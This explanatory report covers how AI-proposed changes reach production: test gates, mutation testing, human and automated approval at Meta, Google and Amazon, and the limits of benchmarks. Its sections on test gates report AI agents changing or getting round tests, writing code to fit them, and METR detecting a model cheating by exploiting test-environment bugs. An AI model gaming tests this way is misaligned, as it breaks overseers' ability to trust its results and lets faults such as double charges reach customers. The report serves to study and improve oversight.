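# Controlled rollout and audit trails for AI-proposed changes to production systems

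## How software changes reach production and what a maintenance loop does

A production system is the running software and data that real users depend on, such as a bank's payment service or a hospital's booking system. Companies change these systems all the time, and any change can break something that worked before. Controlled rollout means releasing a change in steps, checking it at each step, and keeping a way to undo it if it does harm. An audit trail is a protected, ordered record that an outsider can use to reconstruct what changed, who changed it, on what authority, and with what result.

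Engineers developed controlled rollout and audit trails for changes that people write. AI agents now also find faults in running software and write fixes for them. These agents are programs in which a language model works through a task by reading files, running commands and acting on the results. At some firms, their fixes go live without anyone having read them. "Change" here means any alteration to a production system's code, configuration or data, as well as a direct action such as restarting a server.

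### The path of an ordinary change

Suppose an online shop promises free delivery on orders of £50 or more, but its program grants it only on orders above £50. A customer whose order comes to exactly £50 then pays for postage. Changing "greater than" to "greater than or equal to" in the program fixes the fault. *Repairnator patches programs automatically* (Monperrus, Urli and colleagues, 2019) uses nearly the same fault to illustrate what a machine could repair.

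A programmer at the shop makes the edit on a branch, a separate copy of the code, where it can't affect anyone using the software. She saves it as a commit, a recorded change with her name, the time and a short note on its purpose. The version control system keeps every commit, so the shop can see what the code looked like on any earlier date.

Next she opens a pull request, a proposal to merge her branch into the shared code from which the shop builds its releases. Engineers at Meta call this a diff. On GitHub, the largest platform for storing and sharing code, a pull request is a web page. GitHub's help page *Pull requests* lists its parts as the description and discussion, the commits, the results of automated checks, and a view of the changed files. The pull request also shows anything still blocking the merge, such as a missing approval. GitHub's *About pull requests* includes a reviewable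 history of what changed and why among the benefits, so a pull request already provides a small part of an audit trail.

Opening the pull request starts the automated checks, which programmers call continuous integration. A server compiles the code, which means translating it into a form a machine can run, and then runs the project's tests. A test is a small program that feeds a known input to a piece of the shop's code and compares the result with the right answer. The delivery rule needs tests with baskets of £49.99, £50 and £50.01. The original fault got through because nobody had written the £50 test, so our programmer adds it.

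Other checks run at the same time. Tom's Hardware, in *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code required extra 4 million CPU cores*, mentions searches for leftover to-do notes, code layout checks, and integration tests, which check whether the new code still works with the programs and services around it. One failed test fails the whole run, and Monperrus and colleagues put the share of failed runs at about one in four. A check that a change must pass before it can go further is called a test gate.

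A colleague then reads the changed lines. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes how reviewers usually comment on particular lines and the change's author revises them until the change is approved or the author abandons it. Reviewers catch defects, ask for clearer code and suggest other designs. Each firm decides how many people must approve a change and who they must be, and Meta now lets an automated system approve some low-risk changes without a human reading them.

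After approval, the programmer merges her branch. The change doesn't reach customers until the company builds a new version of the program and installs it on the machines that serve them. A cautious company does this as a staged rollout. It sends a small share of traffic, the canary, to the new version, compares the results with the old version's, and increases the share if they are similar. It may also put the new code behind a feature flag, a switch that turns released code on or off without another release.

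From then on, the shop monitors the system. Its servers continuously produce measurements (requests per second, the share that fail, the time each takes) and logs (line-by-line records of events). When a measurement crosses a limit, the engineer on call gets an alert. If the new version caused the problem, the engineer can return the system to the earlier one, which is called a rollback. An incident is an event in which the system fails its users badly enough to need a response. The delivery fix causes no incidents, and the programmer moves on to something else.

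### The maintenance loop

In that story, a person noticed the fault, wrote the fix and watched the result. In a maintenance loop, an AI agent does this repeatedly. It detects a problem, proposes a change, has the change checked and released, and observes what happens. That observation starts the next cycle, and if the problem persists, the agent tries something else.

Google runs a loop of this kind called AI Operator. *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes its steps (SRE is site reliability engineering, the work of keeping large services running). When an alert arrives, the agent opens several investigations in parallel, guided by examples of how human experts handled similar incidents. It picks a probable cause and a mitigation, which a person must first accept where Google's scale of autonomy levels requires it. Then it waits for a set period. If the alert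 clears, the loop ends; if not, the agent investigates again and forms a new plan. If it cannot find the cause, or the case is outside its limits, it passes the incident to an engineer along with everything it has found.

Meta uses an agent called RACER for routine maintenance. RACER writes code changes in a sandbox, an environment sealed off from the live system, and runs verification steps before it submits a diff. It revises the diff when a reviewer comments or a test fails. Another mode, RACER Maintainer, finds work on code-quality dashboards, creates the tasks, generates the diffs, assigns reviewers and manages the queue. Adams and colleagues report about 3,000 merged RACER diffs a week, 59% of them without human revisions. That percentage comes from well-defined chores, such as deleting dead code or moving to a newer framework, and is little evidence of how the agent would perform during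 an outage.

### Proposals, direct actions and changes to the agent

Accounts of AI in software operations often run together three things that need different controls.

An agent proposes a change as text in a pull request, which has no effect until a person or a rule approves it. People can read the text before it is approved and also a year later.

A direct action on a running system does not wait in a pull request before taking effect. In Google's example, "draining a cell", the agent removes a group of machines from the load balancer, the component that distributes incoming requests, so that traffic goes elsewhere. This changes no code, so a code reviewer has nothing to read and the pull request's tests never run. Papapanagiotou and colleagues point out that a drain that is low-risk under normal conditions can be high-risk during a regional peak in traffic.

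Configuration changes can fall into either category, depending on whether any step separates the agent's decision from its effect. For example, an agent changes a time limit through a pull request if the limit is set in a file in the shared code, but the change takes effect immediately if the limit is set in a live control panel.

Changing the agent itself, by giving it a new model, a rewritten prompt or another tool, leaves the shop's code as it was but may change every later proposal. RACER works from what Meta calls runbooks, ready-made prompts that hold the instructions, constraints and context for one type of task. Editing one sentence in a runbook may change every diff that RACER later writes from it. Google treats its operations agents as software with their own releases, and each release must pass an evaluation. Every night it runs the agents against recent real incidents. A mitigation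 counts as correct only if it exactly matches the reference answer, including the program and version, so a vague suggestion to "rollback" gets no credit.

### Repair before language models

Parts of the loop are older than the language models that now drive it. Around 2009, some researchers began building programs that search for patches to known bugs, work that became the field of automated program repair. For years they measured success on old bugs that developers had already fixed. Repairnator, a bot that a French and Swedish group ran from 2017, worked on bugs that had not yet been fixed.

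Repairnator monitored a public continuous integration service for failed tests, reproduced each failure on its own machines and ran several repair algorithms on it. If an algorithm found a patch, a team member reviewed it and sent it to the project as a pull request. *How to Design a Program Repair Bot?* (Urli and Seinturier, 2018) reports that Repairnator studied 11,523 test failures across 1,609 projects and produced patches for 15 different bugs. During 2017, none of the patches was both early enough and good enough to compete with a human fix.

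Repairnator's first success came on 12 January 2018, when a build failed at about 12:30. The bot had a patch by 1:18, and the developer had merged it by 2:10, remarking that he thought he had already fixed the problem. Over the following months, the bot processed 6,173 failures. The team proposed 12 patches and developers accepted five, fewer than one for every thousand failures. The team submitted the patches under the name of an invented junior engineer, Luc Esape, because earlier research had found that developers accept identical contributions less readily from bots. The false name made the experiment fairer, but it hid the patches' origin, which an audit trail is meant to record.

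In 2018, Facebook announced SapFix, an internal tool for fixing bugs. According to Facebook's *Finding and fixing software bugs automatically with SapFix and Sapienz*, a testing tool called Sapienz found crashes in the Android app and helped locate the faulty code. SapFix could then revert all or part of the code change that had introduced the crash, apply a template drawn from past human fixes, or make small changes to the crashing statement until one worked. It checked whether each candidate fix compiled, whether the crash persisted and whether new crashes appeared, then sent the result to a human reviewer. SapFix could not deploy its own fixes, and it dealt with bugs that testing had caught before they reached production.

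Both tools therefore automated the stretch from detection to proposal and left the decision to people. Neither followed a fix into production to see what it did there. Their repertoire was narrow as well, whereas an agent built on a language model can attempt almost any alteration to almost any program. By September 2026, on GitHub's figures as Tom's Hardware reports them, agents started more than 40% of pull requests on the platform, up from 17% in March. (GitHub also hosts hobby projects and experiments, so the share for production systems may be quite different.)

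### A payment fix with a rare fault

The shop in our example handles 1,000 checkout requests a second. For each one, its program asks a payment provider to charge the customer's card and waits for an answer. If no answer comes within a set time, the program stops waiting, which is called a timeout, and the customer sees an error. One afternoon the provider slows down and timeouts become more frequent. The agent that monitors the shop's measurements opens a pull request with two changes. The program would wait longer before timing out, and if it still had no answer, it would send the request again, which is called a retry.

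The fix reduces failed checkouts, and the alert clears. Many of the missing answers were just late and now arrive within the longer wait, and retrying gets most of the others.

But sometimes the provider has charged the card and only the confirmation is lost, so the retry charges the customer again. This happens in 1 request in 100,000, which at the shop's volume means one double charge every 100 seconds on average, or 864 a day if traffic is steady around the clock. Each charge is a valid payment on its own, so the program records a success and no error count rises. The usual protection is to give every payment a unique label so that the provider can recognise and ignore repeats, but the agent's change doesn't include one.

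### The argument for releasing changes unread

Firms have a plain motive for letting a change like this through without a human reader: there are too many changes to read. At Meta the number of diffs per developer per month rose by 51% in a year, with agents behind more than 80% of the increase, and Adams and colleagues add that the share of diffs reviewed within 24 hours is falling. Papapanagiotou and colleagues expect line-by-line review, at four to ten times today's volume of code, to end in tired reviewers who approve without looking. They would have engineers review designs and policies instead. Both papers come from companies that want to ship more code, and a shortage of readers does not make an unread change any safer. The justification has to come from the controls. As an argument, it runs:

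A firm can release AI-made changes without a person reading each one, because

1. automated tests stop most bad changes;
2. approval effort goes where the risk is;
3. a staged release reveals harm while few users are exposed to it;
4. the firm can undo the harm;
5. no change reaches production outside these controls;
6. records show who did what and why;
7. a good record predicts good performance.

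Changes can still go wrong under these controls, as changes written and reviewed by people do. The tests do not have to be perfect, because staged release and rollback are there to handle faults that the tests miss. But there is no similar backup if an agent can bypass the controls. If it can act directly on the payment service, the controls do not protect that service, however good they are. Records help a firm trace particular faults and decide whether to give an agent more freedom.

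Several safeguards might catch the double charge. A test might simulate a lost confirmation, a rule might send all payment code to a human reviewer, or someone might compare charges with orders while the canary release is still small. If none of these catches it, the shop must be able to find and refund every customer who paid twice.

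## What passing the automated tests shows

The argument's first premise is that automated tests stop most bad changes. A test gate can err by passing a bad change, which then moves towards customers, or by blocking a good one, which wastes work and leaves the original problem in place. Stricter tests usually let fewer bad changes through but block more good ones.

Most gates combine integration tests with unit tests and regression tests. A unit test checks one small piece of code by itself, such as the shop's delivery rule. A regression test checks that a change hasn't broken something that worked before.

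Programmers call the source of a test's expected result the oracle. Detecting some faults, such as crashes, needs no special oracle because they are wrong in any program. To detect other faults, somebody has to know what the program should do. Becker, Chen and colleagues point out in *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (2026) that this knowledge is usually vague and informal, and sometimes nobody has stated it. A passing run therefore shows that the program gave the expected results on the inputs somebody thought to try. For the delivery rule, those inputs did not at first include £50.

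### How many bad changes get through

Suppose 10% of an agent's proposals are bad, and the shop's gate stops 90% of the bad ones and passes 95% of the good ones. (These figures are invented for illustration.) Out of 1,000 proposals, 100 are bad and 10 of those pass. The other 900 are good and 855 of those pass. Bayes' rule turns these rates into the probability that a change is bad, given that it has passed:

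P(bad | passed) = (0.10 × 0.10) / (0.10 × 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.95) = 0.010 / 0.865 ≈ 1.2%

The gate has cut the share of bad changes from 10% to about 1.2%. But the harm to customers depends on the number of bad changes, which grows with the volume of proposals even if the gate works as well as before.

| | 250 proposals a day, 10% bad | 1,000 a day, 10% bad | 1,000 a day, 20% bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad changes released per day | 2.5 | 10 | 20 |
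| Good changes blocked per day | about 11 | 45 | 40 |
| Share of passed changes that are bad | 1.2% | 1.2% | 2.6% |

The 20% column might describe a team that has started giving its agent harder work. The gate's error rates are the same, but a change that passes is more than twice as likely to be bad.

If engineers propose 1,000 changes a day and 10% are bad, the gate blocks 135 changes, 45 of which are good. An engineer who finds nothing wrong with a third of the blocked changes may start to override the gate.

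A firm can find out how often its gate blocks good changes by reading the blocked ones. The miss rate is much harder to measure, because a bad change that passes looks like any other until something breaks, and the double charge doesn't even raise the error count. Of the figures in the example, the 90% is the one a real firm is least likely to know.

### Several gates with the same gap

The obvious answer to a 10% miss rate is a second gate. If that one also misses 10%, it seems that only 1% of bad changes should get past both, and a third gate would bring this down to 0.1%. The calculation is valid only if the gates miss different things. The correct formula is

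P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses | first missed)

and the last term can be far higher than 10%.

If eight of 100 bad changes go wrong only in a situation that nobody specified, both gates miss all eight. If each gate also misses two of the other 92, more or less at random, its miss rate is still 10%. But together the gates let through slightly more than eight bad changes, where multiplying their miss rates predicted one. A third gate with the same gap would still let those eight through.

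This can happen even if people build the gates independently, because some faults are hard for everyone to catch. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) cites an experiment by the software researchers Knight and Leveson, who found that programs written independently to do the same job tended to fail in correlated ways. If one language model writes the code, the tests and perhaps the review, a single misreading of the task can affect all three.

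### How tests compare with expert judgement

The best evidence on both errors comes from benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing AI models. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real problem reports from 12 open-source Python projects. An agent receives a report and the code from before a human fixed the problem. Hidden tests then check the agent's patch. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed, and others are regression tests.

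In March 2026, METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared those grades with the judgement of maintainers, the people who decide what enters a project's shared code. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches, nearly all of which had passed the tests. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had previously merged, and METR did not tell them where any patch came from. The maintainers accepted 68% of the human patches, so METR scaled the AI results against that figure rather than 100%.

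After this adjustment, the share of patches that the maintainers would merge was on average 24.2 percentage points below the share that passed the tests. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the passing patches. Some broke other code or didn't solve the reported problem. Others had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, which makes later programmers' work harder but doesn't immediately harm customers. So probably well under half of the passing patches were faulty.

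METR also cautions that the agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers normally revise their work after comments. It adds that the newest model in the study dates from 2025 and that later ones may do better. Still, the study establishes that passing the tests was quite different from getting an expert's approval for these patches, even though the projects' own programmers had written the tests.

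Automated tests can also reject correct patches. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that one of OpenAI's models had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and 59.4% of the tasks had serious flaws in the tests or the problem description. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details of the human solution that a correct patch didn't need. In 18.8%, they checked for behaviour that the description never mentioned.

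One of the tasks concerns a tool that draws diagrams of programs. The human who fixed it created a function called `get_annotation`, and the tests load that function by name. The problem report doesn't mention the name, so an agent that solves the problem with a differently named function fails. In another task, the human fix dealt with three problems, and the tests cover all three even though the description covers only one.

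OpenAI chose tasks that its model often failed, so the 59.4% rate does not apply to the whole benchmark. Still, the 82 flawed tasks make up 16% of all 500, even though three experts had independently checked every task in 2024. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, also labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 broken tasks, and a panel of engineers found 249. This audit covered both kinds of error, finding overly strict tests as well as tests so thin that an incomplete fix could pass. The AI-assisted process identified thin tests as the main fault in 4.1%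 of tasks, compared with 9.4% for the engineers. The gap may exist because a missing check is harder to spot than a wrong one.

METR's check of blocked patches gave a much lower figure. Its maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found a wrongly rejected patch in only one task. The two results are compatible because a badly written test causes a wrong rejection only when the patch is good. OpenAI counted tests that could reject a correct solution, while METR counted rejected patches that a maintainer would have merged.

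Unlike on a benchmark, the agent can usually read the tests in a firm's own gate, so it can see that they require a function called `get_annotation` and supply one. This access prevents many of the wrongful blocks, but it also lets the agent write code to suit the tests.

### Passing without solving the task

Agents sometimes satisfy a test without solving the task behind it. An agent that works until every test passes may stop at any change that achieves this, including code that handles little beyond the tested cases. Sion and April cite experiments in which agents often changed or got around tests that conflicted with the written specification.

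The effect can be large enough to spoil a measurement. In its June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) tried to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses methods the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had run in the same set-up.

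METR's estimate of the time horizon depends on how it scores the cheating attempts. Counting them as failures gives about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40), discarding them gives 71 hours (13 to 11,400), and counting them as successes gives over 270 hours. METR considers none of these estimates a robust measurement, and notes that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

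The rate of cheating on these long and difficult evaluation tasks is weak evidence of how often an agent would cheat while fixing a shop's checkout. But a company's test gate, like the most lenient of METR's three methods, counts every pass as a success unless someone investigates how the agent got it.

### Separating the tests from the code's author

The most direct protection is to keep the agent away from the tests. A firm can refuse any pull request in which an agent alters an existing test, or send it to a person for review, and it can run the final tests on a machine that the agent cannot reach. The firm cannot refuse every test change, because some are necessary, such as updating the £50 test when the shop raises its free delivery threshold to £60. Protecting the test files also doesn't help detect faults that no test covers.

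A firm can also hide the tests from the agent altogether. Sion and April propose giving the agent only a counterexample when its code fails, with the input, the result and the rule the code broke. The agent then cannot write code to fit the test. But if a hidden test requires a detail that the specification leaves out, the agent has no way of knowing to include it. OpenAI found this problem in the benchmarks.

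Papapanagiotou and colleagues at Google go further and require "independent harnesses", meaning that the agent that writes the code must be strictly isolated from the agent that defines the tests or reviews the result. They argue that otherwise the assumptions behind the code carry over into the tests, and a requirement that the coding agent overlooked goes unchecked.

Sion and April tested an arrangement of this kind. Their builder, Claude Sonnet 5.5, wrote three small services from written specifications, along with its own tests. A second copy of the model, which had not seen the builder's conversation or tests, then wrote more tests, first from the specification alone and then with the code in view. The researchers compared the two sets of tests on 46 deliberately faulty versions of the services, each of which passed a small set of basic tests.

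Over five runs, the builder's tests detected 85.1% of the faults and the separate verifier's tests detected 95.4%. Both sets of tests detected 34 of the 46 faults equally often. Of the other 12, the verifier's tests detected 11 more often. The builder had usually written the relevant code correctly but not tested it, so a later change could have broken it without any test failing. Most of the verifier's advantage came from tests it wrote before seeing the code.

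Using a different company's model as the verifier brought no gain. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 detected 85.1%, the same as the builder's own tests. This was only one pair of models, and GPT-5.5 may have been worse at this job, so the result doesn't settle whether using different models helps. It does show that a fresh start can help even with the same model.

The verifier also made the second error far more often. All 15 of the builder's final programs were correct, but a gate that used all the verifier's tests would have blocked 14 of them. Much of this happened because the researchers' software couldn't run tests written in a certain common format and recorded them as failures. After they fixed this, the gate would still have blocked eight of the 15.

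Only 0.7% of the verifier's tests were truly wrong, but they caused so much trouble because a single failed test blocks a change. If each test in a suite of 100 has a 0.7% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance of at least one wrong test is 1 − 0.993¹⁰⁰, or about 50%. A firm that doubles the number of AI-written tests to catch more faults will also block more good changes, unless the wrong tests are removed.

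Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026) report a much bleaker result in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*. They had five language models write short Python programs and collected 73,785 faulty ones. More than half were easy to expose, so they set those aside and kept only the hardest remaining fault for each task and model, 6,066 in all. Then they had models write tests for the faulty programs.

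In 32% to 39% of cases, depending on how the researchers selected the tests, at least one test input made the faulty program give a different answer from a correct one. Yet the tests reported a failure in only 1% to 2% of cases, because the models had seen the faulty code and recorded its behaviour as the expected result. When the researchers hid the code and gave the models only the task description, detection improved by 6.6 percentage points on average, and reached 29% in the best case.

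These numbers come from the hardest faults and from mostly small or old models, so they can't be used to estimate how many faults slip through at a firm with a strong agent. Another cause of the gap between 85% and 2% is that Sion and April's builder wrote its tests alongside correct code, and the researchers then ran them on faulty versions. Hamidi and colleagues' models, by contrast, wrote their tests alongside faulty code. In a maintenance loop, an agent that has just written a bad fix is in the same position as those models, so any tests it adds may only confirm its mistake.

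### Planting faults to test the tests

Since real misses are hard to count, researchers and some companies use artificial faults instead. In mutation testing, a tool plants a small fault in working code and runs the tests again to see whether any fail. If none do, the tests have a gap. In the shop's repaired delivery rule, the tool might change "greater than or equal to" back into "greater than". The £50 test would catch that fault, but the £49.99 and £50.01 tests alone would not.

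Those two tests would still score 100% on line coverage, the more common measure, which is the share of a program's lines that the tests run. Both tests run the faulty line, but the program gives the right answer for both baskets.

Meta has used the technique on its own apps since 2024. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) describes ACH, a system that starts from a description of a company concern, in this case privacy breaches. A language model plants faults of that type, and the system keeps those the existing tests miss. The model then writes a test that passes on the original code and fails on the faulty version.

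ACH processed 10,795 classes (units of code) and produced 9,095 altered versions that compiled and passed all existing tests. Not all of these contained a real fault, because some changes don't affect what a program does, and no test can catch them. In a sample of 381 the researchers checked by hand, 93 only added a comment about a bug and left the working code unchanged. ACH classified 4,660 of the 9,095 as real faults and wrote 571 new tests. Engineers at two of the apps accepted 73% of the tests they reviewed. Nearly half of the 571 added no line coverage, so a team that selected tests by coverage would have discarded them.

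*Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026) found that AI-written tests from ten model configurations caught between 90.2% and 96.2% of planted faults, compared with 88.3% for human-written tests of the same code. However, the human-written tests were more likely to run without errors.

How much that shows depends on whether planted faults resemble real ones. Earlier research found that they resemble human mistakes reasonably well, but Hamidi and colleagues found no such match for language models' mistakes. Tests they chose to catch planted faults were hardly better at catching the real ones. Their study covers only short programs, but it is a reason to be careful with scores above 90%. Independence is also a concern, because ACH uses one model to plant the faults, judge them and write the tests. *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code*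 (2026) avoids this by planting faults according to fixed rules, so they don't depend on any model under test.

A more basic limit of ACH is that its tests have to pass on the current code, so they protect whatever the code does now, right or wrong. Meta's newer method, which Becker and colleagues describe, therefore looks for tests that fail on the proposed change. For a diff that seems risky, a language model infers what the author was trying to do and lists ways it could go wrong. The system plants each of those faults in the old version of the code, writes a test that catches it, and runs that test on the new version. If the test passes on the old code without the fault but fails on the new code, the diff has changed the code's behavior, perhaps by accident.

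The method produced at least one such failure for 7.9% of the diffs it wrote tests for, compared with 1.6% with tests from ACH. Most of these failures are harmless, since changing behaviour is often the point of a diff. A combination of models and fixed rules removes the least promising cases, and in this trial people checked the rest and asked engineers about 41 of them. Eight were real faults, including four that Becker and colleagues judge would have caused serious failures, but nobody knows how many faults the method missed. The false alarms took the engineers a few minutes each.

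### The test that catches the double charge

Premise 1, that tests stop *most* bad changes, is plausible on the evidence above when the specification is clear and someone other than the code's author writes some of the tests. The payment fix is an example of a bad change that tests can miss.

Tests of the checkout don't normally take real money, so the programmer writes a stand-in, a small program that imitates the payment provider. Two tests are obvious for the agent's fix. In one, the stand-in responds late, and the test checks that the shop waits long enough. In the other, the stand-in ignores the first request and responds to the second, and the test checks that the customer gets a confirmation. The fix passes both.

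The stand-in ignored the first request and took no money, so the retry was safe. But in the rare fault, the provider charges the card and then the confirmation gets lost. The two situations look the same to the shop's program. They differ only in the provider's records, which neither test checks.

Running more tests of the same kind would hardly help. Suppose the shop made 10,000 practice purchases on a test system that, like the live one, loses 1 confirmation in 100,000. There would be about a 10% chance of losing even one confirmation during the tests. If one were lost, a test that only checks for a confirmation on the customer's screen would still pass.

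The test that catches the fault creates the rare event on purpose. The stand-in for the payment provider records a charge, withholds the confirmation, and then answers the retry. The test then counts the recorded charges and expects exactly one. The agent's version produces two, so it fails every time, however rare the event is in live traffic. If the fix had given each payment a unique label, and the stand-in ignored repeated labels as the real provider does, the count would be one.

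Sion and April use almost this case to illustrate what a firm should write down before it accepts any code. Their sample requirement is that retrying a payment never creates a second transaction, and their sample report blocks a change that violates it. The report also lists simultaneous retries from several servers as unverified, because the test environment cannot reproduce them. One of the faults planted in their experiment attached the payment label to a customer's login session instead of to the customer, and the builder's own tests never caught it.

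Ordinary mutation testing probably wouldn't have led the shop to the right test, because it alters existing code and the problem with the agent's fix is that it's missing something. Meta's newer method has a better chance, since double charging is an obvious entry on a list of the risks of retrying payments. The old checkout charges the card once in this situation, even though the customer sees an error, so the test would pass there and fail on the agent's version. An engineer would then have to say whether the second charge was intended.

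## Who or what approves a change

A person or a rule has to approve or reject an agent's payment fix, whether every test passes or one shows that the fix charges a card twice. According to premise 2, approval effort goes where the risk is, so reviewers read a change to payments carefully and spend little time on a deleted comment.

A reviewer reads a change to work out what it does and what could go wrong, while an approver permits it to join the shared code. Somebody must also be accountable for the result, which includes getting a fault repaired, explaining it to customers and preventing another. At the online shop, one colleague might review, approve and answer for the delivery fix, but these roles tend to separate when agents write the changes. An AI model can review code, and a firm can let the model's verdict count as approval, but the shop still has to name a person to explain 864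 double charges to its bank.

Anthropic's *The AI-Native SDLC playbook* (SDLC is the software development life cycle) separates reviewing a change from approving it. AI agents review each pull request and rank the problems they find, but by default their findings neither approve nor block the change. A code owner, the person responsible for that part of the code, approves it, and the agent that wrote the change cannot. Accountants call this separation of duties and use it to prevent clerks from authorising their own invoices.

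### A person approves everything

The most cautious policy is to let AI help with everything except the decision. *AI-driven Software Development* (2026) recommends that AI prepare pull requests, explain them and flag risks, while people approve them, especially when a change affects security, the system's overall design or anything close to production. It also recommends showing the reviewer which parts AI helped to write and what task it was given. For the payment fix, a reviewer would see that the task was to reduce failed checkouts, and might notice that it didn't mention charging the customer only once.

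Human review is limited by reading time. If a firm's engineers and agents propose 1,000 changes a day and each takes ten minutes to read, reviewing them takes about 167 hours, or the whole working day of 21 people. A firm without that many reviewers either builds up a queue or starts approving changes that nobody has read properly.

*Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (Soualhi and Suleiman, 2026) studied 26,999 merged pull requests that people and agents had opened on popular open-source GitHub projects in June and July 2025. It focused on those that changed both the application and its deployment infrastructure, the files that control how the software is tested, built and installed. These pull requests deserve a close look because they can alter the checks themselves.

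Depending on the dataset, 43% to 56% of the agents' pull requests of this kind merged without outside review, typically within about half an hour. Reviewed ones typically took 16 to 50 hours to merge.

Even among contributors who had no right to merge their own work, the odds of a human review were 63.7% lower for an agent's pull request than for a person's. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so if people's pull requests had a 73% chance of review, agents' would have a chance of about 50%. Part of the gap may be harmless, since a maintainer who asks an agent for a change may check the result without leaving a recorded review. The agents of mid-2025 were also weaker than today's, and maintainers may treat the newer ones differently. But the figures show that a project can require a person to merge a change and still have little evidence that anyone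 read it.

### Senior sign-off and the dispute at Amazon

A firm that can't review every change closely might reserve its most experienced reviewers for changes made with AI. Press reports in March 2026 attributed a rule like this to Amazon, which denies having introduced it.

Amazon's retail site had several outages in early March. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* reports that on 2 March a fault showed customers wrong delivery times at checkout and caused about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders. An outage on 5 March reportedly led to another 6.3 million lost orders.

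The Financial Times obtained an internal briefing about the outages. According to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, the briefing described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius" and linked them to "Gen-AI assisted changes". Blast radius means how much of a system, and how many users, a faulty change can harm. Junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer's sign-off for every AI-assisted code change. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) adds that the Financial Times saw two versions of the briefing, and that someone had removed the reference to AI before the meeting where managers were to discuss the briefing.

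Amazon disputed this in a post on its site. It says none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved AI tools. In that one, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon blames user error and systems that let the error spread further than it should have. It says reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools are false, and points out that the Financial Times corrected some of its initial claims. Amazon also told Fortune (2026) that junior and mid-level engineers do not need senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes.

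The two accounts conflict less than they first seem to. Canadian Occupational Safety also describes a 90-day "reset" for about 335 of Amazon's most critical retail systems, again citing internal documents reported by other outlets. Engineers changing those systems would need extra approvals, fuller documentation and automated reliability checks. Amazon could have tightened approval for everyone who works on critical systems without making a rule about AI. The deleted reference is harder to reconcile with Amazon's account. Someone may have removed the line because it was wrong, but outsiders can't tell without the documents.

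The distinction between AI that writes bad code and AI that gives bad advice matters for an approval rule, although the newsletter Last Week in AWS was sarcastic about it. A rule for AI-written code would not have applied to the one incident in which Amazon admits that AI played a part, because a person acted on an AI tool's advice. A rule for all AI-assisted work might have applied, but only if engineers reported every time they asked an AI tool a question.

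Senior sign-off brings in an experienced reader, but the reported rule would require it based on the author's grade and choice of tool, which are poor guides to risk. A junior engineer's AI-assisted spelling correction would need a senior signature, while a senior engineer's AI-assisted change to the payment service would need nothing extra. The reported reset fits premise 2 better because it depends on which system a change affects.

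### How RADAR sorts changes at Meta

Meta decides for each change whether a person needs to read it. Its system, RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), handles diffs of low to medium complexity (Adams et al.).

RADAR first sorts diffs by whether a person or a bot wrote them, then sorts the bots' diffs by the program that produced them. Some of these programs are codemods, which make the same kind of edit in many places. Engineers can approve a codemod once if it follows fixed rules, and RADAR then accepts its diffs without an AI review of each. The output of a codemod that uses a language model can vary, so each diff needs its own checks. Diffs from RACER, the maintenance agent, also need individual checks, and a RACER runbook must have a clean record over the previous 60 days.

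RADAR then applies eligibility rules, which exclude open-source code, code covered by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (an American law on financial reporting) and diffs that require additional reviews. A denylist permanently blocks certain runbooks that have caused incidents or that target sensitive areas. RADAR also excludes runbooks with certain words in their names, such as "test", so that agents don't alter the test infrastructure without human oversight. Human authors need an eligible job and a place on an on-call rota, and interns must have worked at Meta for at least 60 days.

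A diff that meets these rules then needs a low enough Diff Risk Score, which is a machine-learning model's estimate of how likely the diff is to cause harm, mainly a production incident. RADAR sets the cutoff as a percentile. At P5, only the 5% of diffs with the lowest scores qualify, at P20 the lowest 20%, and at P50 the lowest 50%.

| Source of the diff | Usual risk limit | AI review of each diff | Further condition |
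|---|---|---|---|
| Codemod with fixed rules | None | No | Engineers have approved the codemod |
| Codemod using a language model | P20 | Yes | Engineers have vetted its set-up |
| RACER runbook on the list of trusted runbooks | P50 | Yes | Clean record and daily cap |
| Other RACER runbook | P20 | Yes | Clean record and daily cap |
| Person | P5 | Yes | Job, on-call duty and file restrictions |

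Organisations within Meta can change these limits. One has set its limit for bots so loosely that it effectively bypasses the score and relies on the AI reviewer.

That reviewer is a language model that reads the diff and classifies each edit. Removing dead code, tidying the layout, and adding log messages or tests count as safe. Signs of risk include apparent bugs, security weaknesses, slower performance, and large structural changes. The reviewer accepts a diff only if every edit falls into a safe category, it finds no sign of risk, and its confidence is at least 8 out of 10. The model rates its own confidence, and Adams and colleagues don't report how often it is right when it gives an 8.

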